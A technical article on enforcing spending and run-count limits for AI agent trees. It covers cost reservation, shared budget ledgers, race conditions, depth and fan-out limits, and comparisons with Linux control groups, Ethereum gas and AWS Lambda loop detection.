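False usage reports do damage at settlement, when the software uses them to decide how much money to return to the budget. Khan simulated a provider that under-reports, using 1,000 pairs of reservations and costs from real calls. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, with a mean excess of 13.9%. When it reported a fifth, all of them went over, with a mean excess of 137.9%. In a matching run, comparing the ledger with the true bill after every third call reduced the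 excess to 22.9%. Software that never returns money to the budget doesn't need truthful reports, but it uses up the budget several times too fast.

A usage report can be wrong by accident. If a client cancels a reply midway, the final message with the token counts may never arrive. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a partial remedy. When a reply breaks off, Anthropic's gateway, a server that forwards a company's requests to the provider, counts about one output token for every four characters already delivered.

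The last condition is that the software uses the right prices. By default, Anthropic's agent toolkit takes them from a table built into each release. Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* warns that the toolkit's totals can differ from the real bill when prices change or the installed version doesn't recognise a model. Even with a current table, the software has to reserve at the highest rate that might apply. On Opus 5.5, that is the cache-write price of $5 per million tokens rather than the ordinary input price of $4.

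### Khan's test on a retry loop

Khan compared reservation with five existing mechanisms on a retry loop from his catalogue of overruns. Each system ran the loop 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4 with a cap of two cents, which Khan expresses as 2,000 micro-cents of $0.00001 each.

| System | What it limits | Trials over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Steps, up to 20 | 30 of 30 |
| CrewAI | Iterations, up to 5 | 30 of 30 |
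| AutoGen | Turns, up to 4 | 30 of 30 |
| LangGraph with a cost callback | Money, checked after each call | 30 of 30 |
| LiteLLM gateway | Money, checked after each call | 30 of 30 |
| Khan's system | Money, reserved before each call | 0 of 30 |

LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks for building agents. The settings used in this test count steps, so they could not enforce a limit in cents. Khan included them because operators use step counts as a substitute for cost caps. In a companion test with a smaller cap, spending under step counters exceeded the cap by up to 1,395% on an Anthropic model.

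The cost callback and LiteLLM make a fairer comparison because they count money. If a loop doesn't stop by itself, checking after each call will almost always let spending exceed the cap, because the software only starts refusing calls once spending has reached it. The 30 overruns out of 30 therefore follow from the procedure, and the count would be the same whether the excess was a hundredth of a cent or a dollar.

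It's less clear how Khan's own system stayed within the cap. For a later comparison on a newer Sonnet model, he estimates one call in this loop at 6.06 times a cap of 540 micro-cents, or about 3,270. If a call in the main test needed as large a reservation, the system would have refused even the first one, and a system that does nothing can't overspend. Khan describes 2,000 micro-cents as a cap that should admit some calls and refuse others, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. (His dollar figure for the same call also implies a micro-cent a tenth of the size he defines, so the cap may not have been exactly two cents.)

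The 30 trials per system are also weaker evidence than 30 independent trials would be. Khan set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero. Repeated trials were then nearly identical, and on his more cautious reading each system contributes a single observation. He therefore ran 160 trials on two models at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and his system neither exceeded the cap nor wrongly refused a call. Even if all 160 were independent, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.9% at 95% confidence. All of his test workloads were retry loops of some kind, so other kinds of work may be harder for the estimator.

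Khan wrote his system in Rust, whose compiler can reject a program that tries to spend the same budget twice. This made no difference for a single agent, since a four-line Python counter with the same estimator also stayed within the cap in all 30 trials. Ye and Tan's agent contracts, which Khan also set to check the cost before each call, did equally well in another comparison. For a single agent, the protection comes from estimating the cost soundly and refusing a call before it is made. The compiler's check becomes useful when several agents draw on one budget.

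### How much affordable work reservation blocks

If reservations are several times too large, the software will refuse calls that the operator could have afforded. Khan says his default sets aside 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost and the median was 2.5 times, so a minority of very large overestimates raises the mean.

In one trial, he connected the system to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and gave one agent 40 small tasks with a five-cent cap. It completed 22, refused the other 18 and left almost a cent unspent, enough for five more tasks at the average cost of those it completed.

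Settlement returns the excess to the budget after every call, so this waste doesn't build up, and a single agent stops only when the remaining money is less than one reservation. In the Rig trial, the average reservation was about one cent, roughly the amount left over. With a $50 cap, the same agent would also have left about a cent. Reservations that last only as long as a call are never all outstanding at once, so Khan overstates the burden in calculating that a company running 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each commits $3,000 a day in reservations.

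Cost is harder to cap in long conversations that rely on caching. In the hundred-step example, the last call costs about five cents in input if the cache entry is still there, but the software has to reserve $1.04 in case it isn't. The whole run therefore needs a cap of about $4.17 to finish, even though it costs $3.18. When many such runs work in parallel, they hold large reservations at the same time, and calls may have to wait for others to settle.

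Khan responds to the objection by estimating more tightly. An adaptive version of his estimator lowers the median reservation from 2.5 to 2.11 times the actual cost without adding any delay. Asking the provider to count the tokens first lowers it to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but adds an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, or about one and a half to three minutes over a hundred steps. The delay is tolerable for an agent that already spends minutes on test suites, but a user waiting for short replies would notice it.

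An exact count of the input doesn't help predict the length of the reply, so the software still has to reserve enough for the whole output limit. If an agent is allowed to write 30,000 tokens but writes only 500, the software has reserved 60 times what the reply costs. Lowering the output limit is free and takes no time, but a limit that is too low will cut off the occasional long answer.

### Where to put the cap

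A cap in the harness can track the cost of one run tree and stop it without affecting anything else. The dollar cap in Anthropic's agent toolkit works this way, though its count resets when a session resumes. An agent kit from Docker lets operators set budgets for money, tokens and time, either for a whole run or for named agents, and stops the run when any budget runs out. But a harness counts only the calls that pass through it. If an agent can read the provider's access key, it can write a script that calls the model directly, and the harness won't count the cost of those calls.

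A gateway catches such scripts if it holds the only key. With Anthropic's gateway, a company can cap each developer's spending by day, week or month. The gateway compares past spending with the cap before a request and adds the new cost after the reply, so the overshoot bound above applies here too. A cap for a group applies to each member separately, so $100 a day for thirty contractors allows $3,000 a day in total. If the database with the totals doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway lets the request through, unless an administrator has chosen to block such requests. Anthropic made this the default so that a database failure wouldn't stop everyone's work, but the default also suspends every cap until the database recovers. Because the caps apply to developers rather than to runs, a single runaway run can use up a developer's allowance for the month.

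A spending limit on an account with the provider covers every program that uses the account, including any the operator has forgotten. OpenAI's hard limits apply to one project or a whole organisation and reset each month. Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a monthly limit for each workspace, a division of the customer's account. Anthropic also lets customers set workspace limits, and it imposes its own monthly cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier. It assigns tiers automatically based on the customer's history, so growing use may raise the cap from $1,000 to $200,000 unless the customer sets a lower limit.

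Account limits can stop unrelated programs and miss some spending. If a looping agent exhausts a project's monthly limit, the project's other programs stop too, including any that serve the company's customers. Anthropic warns that a spend limit on the default workspace may not count or stop the sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts, although the organisation's limit does both. A provider also cannot count what a customer spends with its competitors.

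Employers can set caps for their staff across several providers. Uber said in April that it had spent its annual AI budget in four months, and Mint reports that the company has limited employees to $1,500 worth of tokens a month for each coding tool. Because the cap applies to each tool separately, someone who uses three tools can spend $4,500 a month.

IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* describes other company rules. Domino Data Lab, a software company, gives every team and employee a monthly token allowance but has built a "self-approval mechanism". To the extent that employees can approve their own overruns, the allowance works more like an alert than a cap. Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, forbids using leading models for some tasks that repeat overnight. This kind of rule takes into account what the work is for, which a dollar limit can't do.

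Some charges do not appear in the model provider's billing records. According to Ramp, 14% of traditional software vendors now bill separately for AI, up from 8% a year earlier. Patrick Anderson of the consultancy Protiviti gives IT Brew the example of a user who asks Copilot for last night's sales. The agent fetches the figures from Salesforce, finds a problem and opens a ticket in ServiceNow. Copilot, Salesforce and ServiceNow all charge by use.

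## Dividing one budget among parent and child runs

In a run tree, the first run and all its descendants together may not spend more than the first run's budget. If that budget is $20, the whole tree may spend at most $20, whether it contains one run or 500.

The easiest way to break this rule is to copy the parent's limit to each child. If each of the 21 runs in the file-review example has its own $20 cap, the tree can spend $420. Copying only what the parent has left is little better. If the parent has spent $5 when it starts the reviewers, and each gets a $15 cap, the tree can still spend $320.

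A harness can keep a whole tree of runs within the first run's budget without tracking the tree's shape. It has to ensure that each run's own spending plus the budgets it gives its children never exceeds the budget it received. A run without children then stays within its budget. If each child's branch (the child and everything below it) stays within the child's budget, the parent's branch stays within the parent's, and so on up to the first run. A grandchild can start five more runs without notifying the first run, because those five can only divide budget the grandchild already has.

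### Limits on a process and limits on a subtree

Unix-like systems have long had per-process limits. An administrator can limit how many seconds of processor time a process may use, and Linux kills a process that reaches the hard limit. A child created with fork inherits the limit, but its count of time used starts at zero.

Suppose each process is limited to 60 seconds of processor time. A program works for 50 seconds, forks and exits. The child starts with a new 60-second limit and a copy of everything the program had in memory, and it does the same. After a day on one processor, the chain has run 1,728 processes and used 24 hours of processor time, though no process has used more than 50 seconds. A limit on the number of processes wouldn't catch the chain either, because it rarely has more than one process alive at once.

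Linux control groups limit the combined resource usage of a set of processes. The kernel adds up the usage of all processes in a group, including those in any groups nested inside it, and a new process starts in its parent's group. If a group has a memory cap of 2 gigabytes, all its processes share that 2 gigabytes, and forking doesn't raise the cap.

For processor time, the kernel keeps a running total for the group, but its built-in cap limits only the rate, for instance to half a second of processor time per second. To enforce a total limit, a supervising program has to check the running total and kill the group when it reaches, say, 60 seconds. A process that has permission to move itself to another group can also escape the limit.

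A step or cost cap on a single agent run resembles the per-process limit, while a cap on a run tree resembles the control group. With a tree cap, the operator still has to decide how the runs share the budget.

### Fixed shares

When a parent starts a child, it can give the child a fixed part of its own budget. *Concordat* (2026) describes an agent programming toolkit that does this for tokens, tool calls and dollars. The toolkit subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's, and if the parent has a limit on a resource, the child must have one too.

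Code that subtracts a child's share from its parent's budget should reject negative amounts. Version 0.0.3 of the toolkit accepted them, so a parent with $10 that gave a child −$5 would have ended up with $15. That version also let agents keep running after they had used up their dollar budgets. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults.

Fixed shares waste money when tasks differ in size. Suppose a parent divides $20 equally among twenty reviewers, and ten of the reviews cost $0.30 each while the other ten cost $1.20. All twenty would cost $15, but the ten expensive ones stop unfinished at $1, and $7 remains unused in the other ten shares. If the parent can take back what a finished child didn't spend, it can give each expensive review another $0.20, provided that those reviewers pause at their limit instead of failing.

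*HiveMind* (2026), a design for scheduling many agents at once, gives each agent a token ceiling from a global pool. It warns the agent at 85% of its ceiling, and at 100% it saves the agent's state to disk and stops it. This preserves the agent's work, but it may stop one agent while others still have tokens to spare.

Shares also shrink quickly with depth. If every run keeps 10% of its budget and divides the rest equally among five children, a first run with $50 gives each child $9.00. Each grandchild gets $1.62, and each of the 125 runs below them gets $0.29. Those 125 runs hold $36.45 between them, yet none can reserve the $0.60 needed for a call like those in the file-review example.

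Fixed shares need very little locking. The parent's ledger needs a brief lock when the parent hands out a share or takes one back. In between, each child tracks its own usage, even if it runs on another machine.

### A shared pool

With a shared pool, all runs in the tree draw on one ledger. Each run reserves money before a call and returns whatever the call doesn't use. The twenty reviews would then all finish for $15, because the expensive ones could use what the cheap ones left unspent.

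A pool has no built-in way of sharing fairly. In another trial with Rig, Khan connected four sub-agents to one pool of five cents. Total spending stayed within the limit, at four cents, but the pool served whichever agent asked first. One agent made eleven calls, and the others made six, four and two.

The parent is especially likely to be unable to make a call when the pool runs low. Suppose $0.50 remains. Reviewers with short conversations can keep going, because they reserve perhaps $0.10 per call. The parent needs $0.60 to read their reports and write the summary, so it can't make its call. The operator has then paid for twenty reviews and gets no summary. To prevent this, the harness can set aside enough money for the parent's last call before any child starts.

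Every run has to reserve budget from the same ledger before each call. The software should lock the ledger only while checking it and recording the reservation, since holding the lock until the model replies would force the runs to take turns. On one machine the delay hardly matters. Khan measured less than 200 nanoseconds for a budget operation, while a model call takes seconds. Runs on several machines need a ledger they can all reach over the network, and the operator has to decide what happens when they can't reach it. Khan's budgets work only within a single process. He outlines a network version but leaves building and testing it fully to future work.

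### Charging every ancestor

Zhang's Agent libOS counts each action towards the usage of the run that takes it and of every ancestor of that run. A run can therefore have its own limit while its actions still count towards its ancestors' limits.

Suppose the first run has a limit of $20, one of its reviewers has a limit of $4, and a verifier started by that reviewer has a limit of $2. The verifier wants to reserve $0.60:

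| Run | Limit | Already spent or reserved | With the new reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | $2.00 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Reviewer | $4.00 | $1.00 | $1.60 |
| First run | $20.00 | $19.50 | $20.10 |

The verifier and the reviewer both have room in their budgets, but the first run doesn't, so the software refuses the call. If it has already added $0.60 to the two lower ledgers, it has to subtract it. The Linux kernel charges memory to nested control groups the same way, working upwards and reversing the charges if a higher group has no room.

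This design allows the children's limits to add up to more than the parent's. Twenty reviewers can each have a limit of $4 under a parent run with $20, because the parent's ledger enforces the total. Little of the budget then goes unused, and a single runaway reviewer can spend no more than $4. But five runaway reviewers can still spend the whole $20 and leave nothing for the other fifteen. Limits that add up to no more than $20 prevent this, but they leave money unused, as fixed shares do.

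Each action has to update every ledger from the acting run up to the first run together, so a run at depth 3 needs four updates per action. The first run's ledger changes with every action, as often as a shared pool would. Agent libOS records reservations in a database transaction, in which either every change takes effect or none does, and allows only one copy of the runtime to write to the database at a time. A parent's ledger also has to remain after the parent ends, or what a surviving child uses would stop counting towards the parent's limit.

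Zhang's counters track resources such as tokens, model and tool calls, data read and written, and processor time, but not money. The runtime counts a model call once even if reaching the provider takes several attempts, and Zhang cautions that the counters are not the provider's bill. An operator who wants a cap in dollars would have to add a dollar ledger to the chain.

| Design | Money that lies idle | Runs that can starve | What the software must lock |
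|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | Whatever cheap runs leave unspent, until they return it | Those with unusually large tasks | The parent's ledger, when it gives or takes back a share |
| Shared pool | Only the excess in current reservations | Slow runs, and runs that need large reservations, often the parent | One ledger, before and after every call |
| Charging every ancestor | Little, if the children's limits may exceed the parent's in total | Any run whose ancestor has nothing left | Every ledger up to the first run, before and after every call |

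### Three children and 60 micro-cents

A shared ledger fails if the software checks it at one moment and records the spending at another. Khan found this fault in several of the reports in his catalogue and built a small experiment around it. Three child agents share a budget of 60 micro-cents, or $0.0006. Each tries to make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. The software estimates each call at 31 micro-cents, but the actual cost is 23.

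The unlocked version is a Python program, and it goes wrong as follows:

1. Child A reads the ledger. Nobody has spent anything and 31 is less than 60, so A sends its call.
2. While A waits for the reply, Python switches to child B. The ledger still stands at zero, so B sends its call too.
3. Child C does the same.
4. The replies arrive, and each child records 23 micro-cents. The total is 69.

Python runs only one child's code at any moment here, but the fault can still occur, even on a single processor, because every model call pauses the child between checking the budget and recording its usage.

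| Version | Budget | Children that made their call | Total spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

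(The locked Rust version used a much shorter prompt, which is why it spent only 1 micro-cent.)

The rows with a zero in the last column differ widely in how much work got done. With a lock, the first child reserves 31 micro-cents, and a second reservation would bring the total to 62, which is over the budget, so the software refuses the other two children. If they had waited for the first call to settle at 23, one more could have gone ahead, since 23 + 31 is 54. With the budget split three ways, each child holds 20 micro-cents but needs 31, so none of them does any work. At a budget of 100, each holds 33 and all three finish.

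Khan again set the temperature to zero, and he treats the result as a demonstration of the mechanism rather than an estimate of how often it occurs. He also wrote the faulty program himself rather than taking it from a real product. Even so, the results of a further test match the arithmetic. With budgets of 50, 60, 69 and 100 micro-cents, the unlocked version overshot exactly when three calls cost more than the budget. It stayed within the budget of 100, so a programmer who tested only that amount would have missed the fault.

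### Budgets that a program cannot copy

Python will run a program even if the programmer forgot the lock, but with Khan's Rust system, the compiler catches the mistake before the program runs.

In Rust, each value has one owner at a time. Passing a value to a function or a child task normally transfers ownership, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old variable. Some types can be copied, but Khan's budget type can't. Its split operation takes one budget and returns two that add up to the same amount, after which the program can no longer use the original. Merging takes two budgets and returns one equal to their sum.

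Khan wrote three Rust versions of the race, and the compiler rejected all of them. One gave the same budget to two children, one tried to clone the budget, and one kept using the parent's budget after splitting it. His shared pool still uses a lock internally, but each reservation drawn from it is move-only, so a sub-agent can't use the same reservation twice.

The compiler doesn't check whether the amounts are right, so it will accept a program that reserves one cent for a call costing ten. A move-only budget also doesn't by itself rule out the negative allowance in *Concordat*. Khan's type rules it out by storing the amount as an unsigned integer.

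The protection also doesn't extend to a second process, to an agent that calls the provider with its own key, or to code that creates a new budget from scratch. Khan allows budgets to be created only in a few approved places in the code, but admits that unsafe code in an outside library could still forge one. He also hasn't proved that the compiled program preserves the guarantee, although he saw no violations in his tests.

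Rust does let a program discard a budget. If a child run crashes while holding its share, the unspent part can be lost. This can't cause overspending, but it leaves less for the other runs in the tree.

Few operators can use any of this today. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust, and his Python version can detect reuse of a budget only while the program is running. Other operators can instead use a correctly locked counter, which held the cap just as well in the experiment.

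### What "zero violations" measured in Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan call the rule for run trees a conservation law. If agent *j* uses *c*ⱼ of some resource and the whole system has a budget *B* for it, then

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≤ *B*,

and the same has to hold separately for tokens, searches and every other resource with a limit.

One way to keep parent and child runs within a shared budget is to hold back a reserve, typically 10–15%, for coordination and surprises. The rest can be divided among the agents equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of their tasks, or according to what they request, up to a ceiling. For example, with 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and three agents whose tasks have difficulty weights of 3, 2 and 1, the agents get 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 tokens.

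When an agent finishes, its unused tokens return to a common pool. Ye and Tan give the amount available as the reserve plus the sum of *b*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ over all finished agents, where *b*ⱼ is an agent's share and *c*ⱼ is what it used. If the first agent in the example finishes after 25,000 tokens, the pool holds 10,000 + 20,000 = 30,000. Their formula doesn't subtract tokens that have since been reallocated from the pool. A ledger used in practice has to subtract them, or the same 30,000 tokens would be available to two agents in turn.

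Ye and Tan tested the scheme on a pipeline of three agents: a researcher that gathers material, an analyzer that looks for patterns in it, and a reporter that writes up the result. They ran the pipeline on each of fifty topics twice, once with contracts and once without. The contracts limited the agents' combined token budgets to 100,000 and the researcher to six web searches. Ye and Tan report "zero conservation violations" in the fifty contracted trials.

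In one of those trials, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. Both statements can be true because they refer to different sums. The software checked the shares when it handed them out, and what it enforced was

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ ≤ *B*.

That guarantees the conservation law only if every agent also stays within its share, so that *c*ⱼ ≤ *b*ⱼ. This agent went 40% over. The trial as a whole stayed within 100,000 tokens only if the other two agents used no more than 44,000 between them. If they had used their full share of 60,000, the total would have been 116,000, and a 10–15% reserve would not have covered the extra 16,000.

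The zero therefore shows that the allocation code never gave out more than it had. It does not measure what the agents consumed. The negative allowances in *Concordat* show why the code is worth testing, but a correct check at the time of allocation will produce a zero in any number of trials.

Ye and Tan present the halted agent as evidence that enforcement works, and enforcement did eventually stop the agent. Elsewhere in their paper, they acknowledge the cause of the overrun, which is that their monitor can measure a call's usage only after the call has ended. Reserving the most each call could use from the agent's share would close the gap between the two sums, as long as the estimates hold.

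The experiment with this pipeline gives little reason to think that dividing the budget made the quality of the reports more consistent. Language models scored the reports, and the variance of the scores was 26.7 times lower under contract, but one disastrous uncontracted trial accounts for most of that difference. Without that trial, the variance was only 1.4 times lower.

### Ethereum's 63/64 rule

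The blockchain Ethereum divides a budget among nested programs. Each operation in these programs, called smart contracts, uses units called gas, and the sender of a transaction sets the limit in advance. A contract can call a second one, which can call a third. Since 2016, a caller has been able to pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas. Unused gas returns to the caller when the call ends. If the called contract uses up everything it received, the caller still has at least 1/64 of its gas and can handle the failure.

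Along a chain of *n* nested calls, the last contract can receive at most (63/64)ⁿ of the original gas, before subtracting what the contracts use themselves. The reserves in Agent Contracts shrink the budget much faster if every level holds one back:

| Levels | 1/64 kept at each level | 10% kept | 15% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 59.0% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 85.4% | 34.9% | 19.7% |
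| 20 | 73.0% | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 20.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Ethereum also limits nesting to 1,024 levels. A transaction that started with 10 million units of gas would have about one unit left at that depth, even if the calls themselves used no gas. Each call actually uses at least 100 units, so the gas runs out before level 470. The budget alone limits the depth of the tree, long before the fixed limit applies.

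Two features of Ethereum make its budget easier to enforce than an agent's. First, as Khan points out, Ethereum sets the price of its own operations, while an agent's operator learns the cost of a model call from the provider afterwards. Ethereum can therefore stop a contract before an operation that would exceed its budget, without generous estimates. Second, nested calls within a transaction run one at a time. The caller is paused while the called contract spends, so the race in Khan's experiment can't occur.

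The fraction itself doesn't transfer well to agents, because a sensible reserve depends on the cost of the parent's last call rather than the size of the budget. A 64th of a $20 budget is 31 cents, about half the cost of that call in the file-review example.

Running children in parallel creates another problem. If a parent with $20 gave its first child 63/64 of the budget and each later child 63/64 of the remainder, the first would get $19.69, the second 31 cents and the third half a cent. In Ethereum, the first call would have returned its unused gas before the second began, but reviewers that start together can't wait for one another's unspent money. A harness that runs them in parallel has to set aside the cost of the parent's last call first and then divide the rest among the children.

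## Limiting the number of runs

A cost cap does little to keep the number of runs small, because a run can be cheap to start. Writing 10,000 tokens of instructions to the cache on Claude Opus 5.5 costs five cents, so a $20 budget leaves room to start as many as 400 runs, along with any pull requests and server load they cause. Operators can limit the runs themselves in four ways:

- A depth limit caps the number of levels below the first run.
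- A fan-out limit caps the children of any one run.
- A concurrency limit caps how many runs in the tree may be active at once.
- A lifetime limit caps how many runs the tree may ever start, including those that have ended.

### Each limit on its own

Suppose the agent in the file-review example can start reviewers, which can start verifiers, and so on. With only one limit in force, the tree can still grow like this:

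| Only limit | A tree it allows | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of 3 | Every run down to depth 2 starts 1,000 children | 1,001,001,001 |
| Fan-out of 5 | Every run starts 5 children | 12,207,031 by depth 10, and still growing |
| Concurrency of 10 | The first run keeps nine children going and replaces each one that ends | No maximum |
| Lifetime total of 50 | Any shape | 50 |

Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a depth limit in its service for building apps without code. Since July 2024, new apps have had a default limit of 10. The limit stops a workflow that keeps scheduling itself, but not one that schedules 1,000 others at once, because each of those is at depth 1. It can also stop legitimate work. If a workflow handles a list of 500 items by scheduling itself once per item, Bubble recommends a limit of 1,000 or more. With a limit that high, if each run scheduled two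 others, the number of runs could grow without any practical bound.

A concurrency limit bounds the rate of runs but not the total. If each review takes six minutes, nine children at a time make 90 runs an hour, or 2,160 a day, for as long as the first run continues. All of them are at depth 1, so adding a depth limit would not help.

Depth and fan-out limits together bound the total number of runs only if the fan-out limit counts every child a run has ever started. In that case, a depth of 3 and a fan-out of 5 allow at most 156 runs, as calculated earlier. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, counts only active children. Its *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives default limits of 5 for depth and five active children per agent session. A session can therefore start five children, wait for them to finish and start five more, any number of times. Because the limit on children applies to each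 session separately, these two settings would also allow 3,906 runs to be active at once.

Even strict limits on depth and fan-out tend to allow far more runs than an operator needs. An operator who wants twenty reviewers has to allow a fan-out of 20, which at a depth of 3 permits 8,421 runs. A lifetime limit of 100 runs would leave room for the reviewers and several verifiers for each of them. Salesforce, which sells business software, limits both the depth and the total size of a graph of linked requests that a customer submits together. Its *Composite Graph Limits* allows a depth of 15 but no more than 500 nodes per graph. Without the node limit, a graph that doubled at each level could contain tens of thousands of nodes.

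### Counting every run in the tree

A lifetime limit needs one counter for the whole tree. If each run has its own limit of 50, the tree has no limit, because every new run can start 50 more. Before starting a run, the harness has to check and raise the counter in one atomic operation, or two parents could both start the last allowed run. It must not lower the counter when a run ends. Resumptions have to count too, since an agent could otherwise continue the same work indefinitely under old IDs.

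When the counter reaches the limit, the harness blocks new runs and notifies the parent, which can finish the remaining work itself or report it as incomplete. One busy branch can use up all the runs before the others get any, just as it can use up a shared pool of money. The operator can prevent this by giving each branch its own allotment.

The other limits are still useful because they act sooner or protect something else. If each run passes its whole task to a child, nothing has been achieved after four runs. A depth limit of 3 stops the chain there, while a lifetime limit of 50 allows another 46 runs. Fan-out limits stop one faulty run from taking every place in the tree. Concurrency limits protect the machine's memory, the test servers and the provider's rate limits, and they give people time to react. At 90 runs an hour, someone who notices the problem after 20 minutes has about 30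 unwanted runs to clean up.

A concurrency limit can also cause a deadlock. Suppose the limit is ten, and ten active runs each try to start a child and wait for its result. If the harness queues the children, none can start until a parent ends, but every parent is waiting for its child to finish. The harness can avoid this by refusing the children instead of queueing them, or by not counting waiting parents toward the limit.

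### Steps within one run

A step limit is no better at limiting the number of runs than it was at limiting cost in Khan's tests.

LangGraph, for example, represents an agent as a graph and executes it in rounds called supersteps. Despite its name, the `recursion_limit` setting caps the number of supersteps. On LangChain's forum, nirgi asked how a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed under a limit of 50 (*What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*). According to a reply based on the source code, each model call takes one superstep, but all the tool calls the model requests together share one. A simple agent that makes *n* model calls therefore uses *n* supersteps for those calls, *n* − 1 for the tool calls between them and one at the start. The total is 2*n*, so 17 model calls use 34 supersteps.

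The same limit can allow different numbers of model calls in two agents. A limit of 50 allows 25 calls when there is no extra code around them, but only 16 if the developer adds one hook that runs as a separate node before each call, perhaps to trim the conversation. The formula is approximate, because it also gives 16 for the setup that the reply attributes to nirgi, who had logged 17.

A step limit doesn't control fan-out, because parallel tool calls share a superstep. A simple agent with a limit of 50 has up to 24 rounds of tools. If it starts twenty children in each round, it starts 480 in all, and a child that runs as its own graph has its own step count. Even so, the step limit was one suggestion when valtahomes asked on the same forum how to limit calls to subagents, in *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?*. LangChain also offers a cap on individual tool calls, which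 limits fan-out more effectively because it counts each parallel call separately.

### How operating systems count processes

To count the runs in a tree, a harness has to identify which runs belong to that tree. This is easier for operating systems, because the kernel creates every process itself.

Linux can limit the number of processes per user. Once a user reaches the limit, further calls to fork fail, except those from privileged processes. This limits a fork bomb, but the count includes all the user's processes, so the fork bomb can also prevent the user from opening a text editor.

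A control group can have its own process limit. If the limit is 100, a fork bomb in the group stops at 100, and programs elsewhere on the machine can still start processes. Both limits count threads, the separate lines of execution within a process, as well as processes. They restrict how many can exist at once, not the total created over time.

The kernel checks the group's limit only when a process in it forks. An administrator can therefore push the count above the limit by moving running processes into the group, but no process in the group can then fork until the count falls below the limit.

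A process stays in its parent's group even after the parent has ended. Links from child to parent are less reliable for this purpose, because Linux assigns a new parent to a process whose own parent has exited. A harness for agents should likewise give every run the identifier of the first run in its tree, as well as that of its parent. It can do so in four steps:

1. It creates a random tree ID when it starts the first run, and records a depth of 0.
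2. When a run asks for a child, it looks up that run's tree ID and depth in its own records.
3. It checks the limits, using the tree ID to find the lifetime counter.
4. If the limits allow it, it starts the child with the same tree ID and a depth one greater.

The model should have no part in copying the ID into each request, because it might omit the ID or get it wrong.

### AWS Lambda's loop detection

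AWS Lambda, an Amazon cloud service, runs a customer's function whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a message arriving in a queue. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, by Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, describes a function that takes orders from one queue and should send the updated orders to another. Because of a misconfiguration, it sends them back to the first queue, so every order invokes the function again.

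Lambda detects the loop through a header that travels with each message. In the header entry `43e12f0f:5`, for example, the first part identifies the function and the 5 means that the same original event has invoked it five times. Lambda increases the number when the function sends a message with a suitable version of AWS's software library, and after about 16 invocations it blocks the next one.

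The blocked message goes back to the queue, which redelivers it until it reaches the queue's own retry limit. Lambda blocks each of these retries but doesn't count them as recursion. If the customer has set up a separate queue for failed messages, the message ends up there.

The number in the header shows an invocation's position in its chain, so the limit of 16 works more like a limit on depth than on total runs. If a faulty function sent two messages each time it ran, both would carry the same number. The function could then run 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁵ = 65,535 times before Lambda blocked every branch, based on the mechanism that Puthran and colleagues describe.

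When messages from several chains arrive in one batch, Lambda uses the highest number in the batch and drops the whole batch if that number exceeds 16. In a batch of ten orders, one looping order can therefore delay the nine normal ones.

Some loops are intentional. A function might read a long list page by page, sending itself a message for each next page. Lambda would stop it after about 16 pages. The customer can switch detection off for that function, but then has no protection if the list never ends. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, Lambda also stops emitting the metric that counts blocked invocations. With detection on, that metric appears immediately, but the email to the customer can take up to three and a half hours.

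### Losing the identifier

Lambda can count the runs in a chain only if every step passes the header on. Detection covers loops that pass through two of AWS's messaging services, its file storage service S3, custom event buses, and direct calls between functions. It does not cover loops that pass through AWS's database DynamoDB. If a function writes a record there and the change invokes the function again, Lambda can't detect that the invocations are related. Lambda can also miss the connection if the function uses an old version of the library. AWS (2026) extended detection to its remaining commercial regions on 31 August.

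Agents can break the chain in similar ways. Suppose a company's server starts a review agent whenever someone opens a pull request. The code-hosting site notifies the server through a webhook, an automatic web request that reports an event. A review agent finds a fault, fixes it and opens another pull request. The webhook for that pull request has no tree ID, so the harness starts a new first run, at depth 0 and with a full budget. If the new agent also opens a pull request, the cycle can go on indefinitely. A lifetime limit of 50 never takes effect, because each tree has only one run.

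The remedy depends on the route:

- **Queue.** The harness can attach the tree ID to each message and read it when the message starts a run. Every program that forwards the message has to preserve the ID.
- **File.** An agent might add tasks to a list that a nightly job hands to new agents. The harness can store the ID alongside each task, but another program may drop it when it rewrites the file.
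- **Webhook.** The hosting site decides what the request contains. The harness can instead record which tree opened pull request 812, and look up that number when the webhook arrives.

Some runs will still arrive without an ID. The harness can count them against a shared limit, such as 100 a day for each trigger. Like Linux's per-user limit, this may block some unrelated work, but it also applies to runs whose origin nobody can trace.

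### What current products count

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex limit depth and concurrency, while most general frameworks limit steps.

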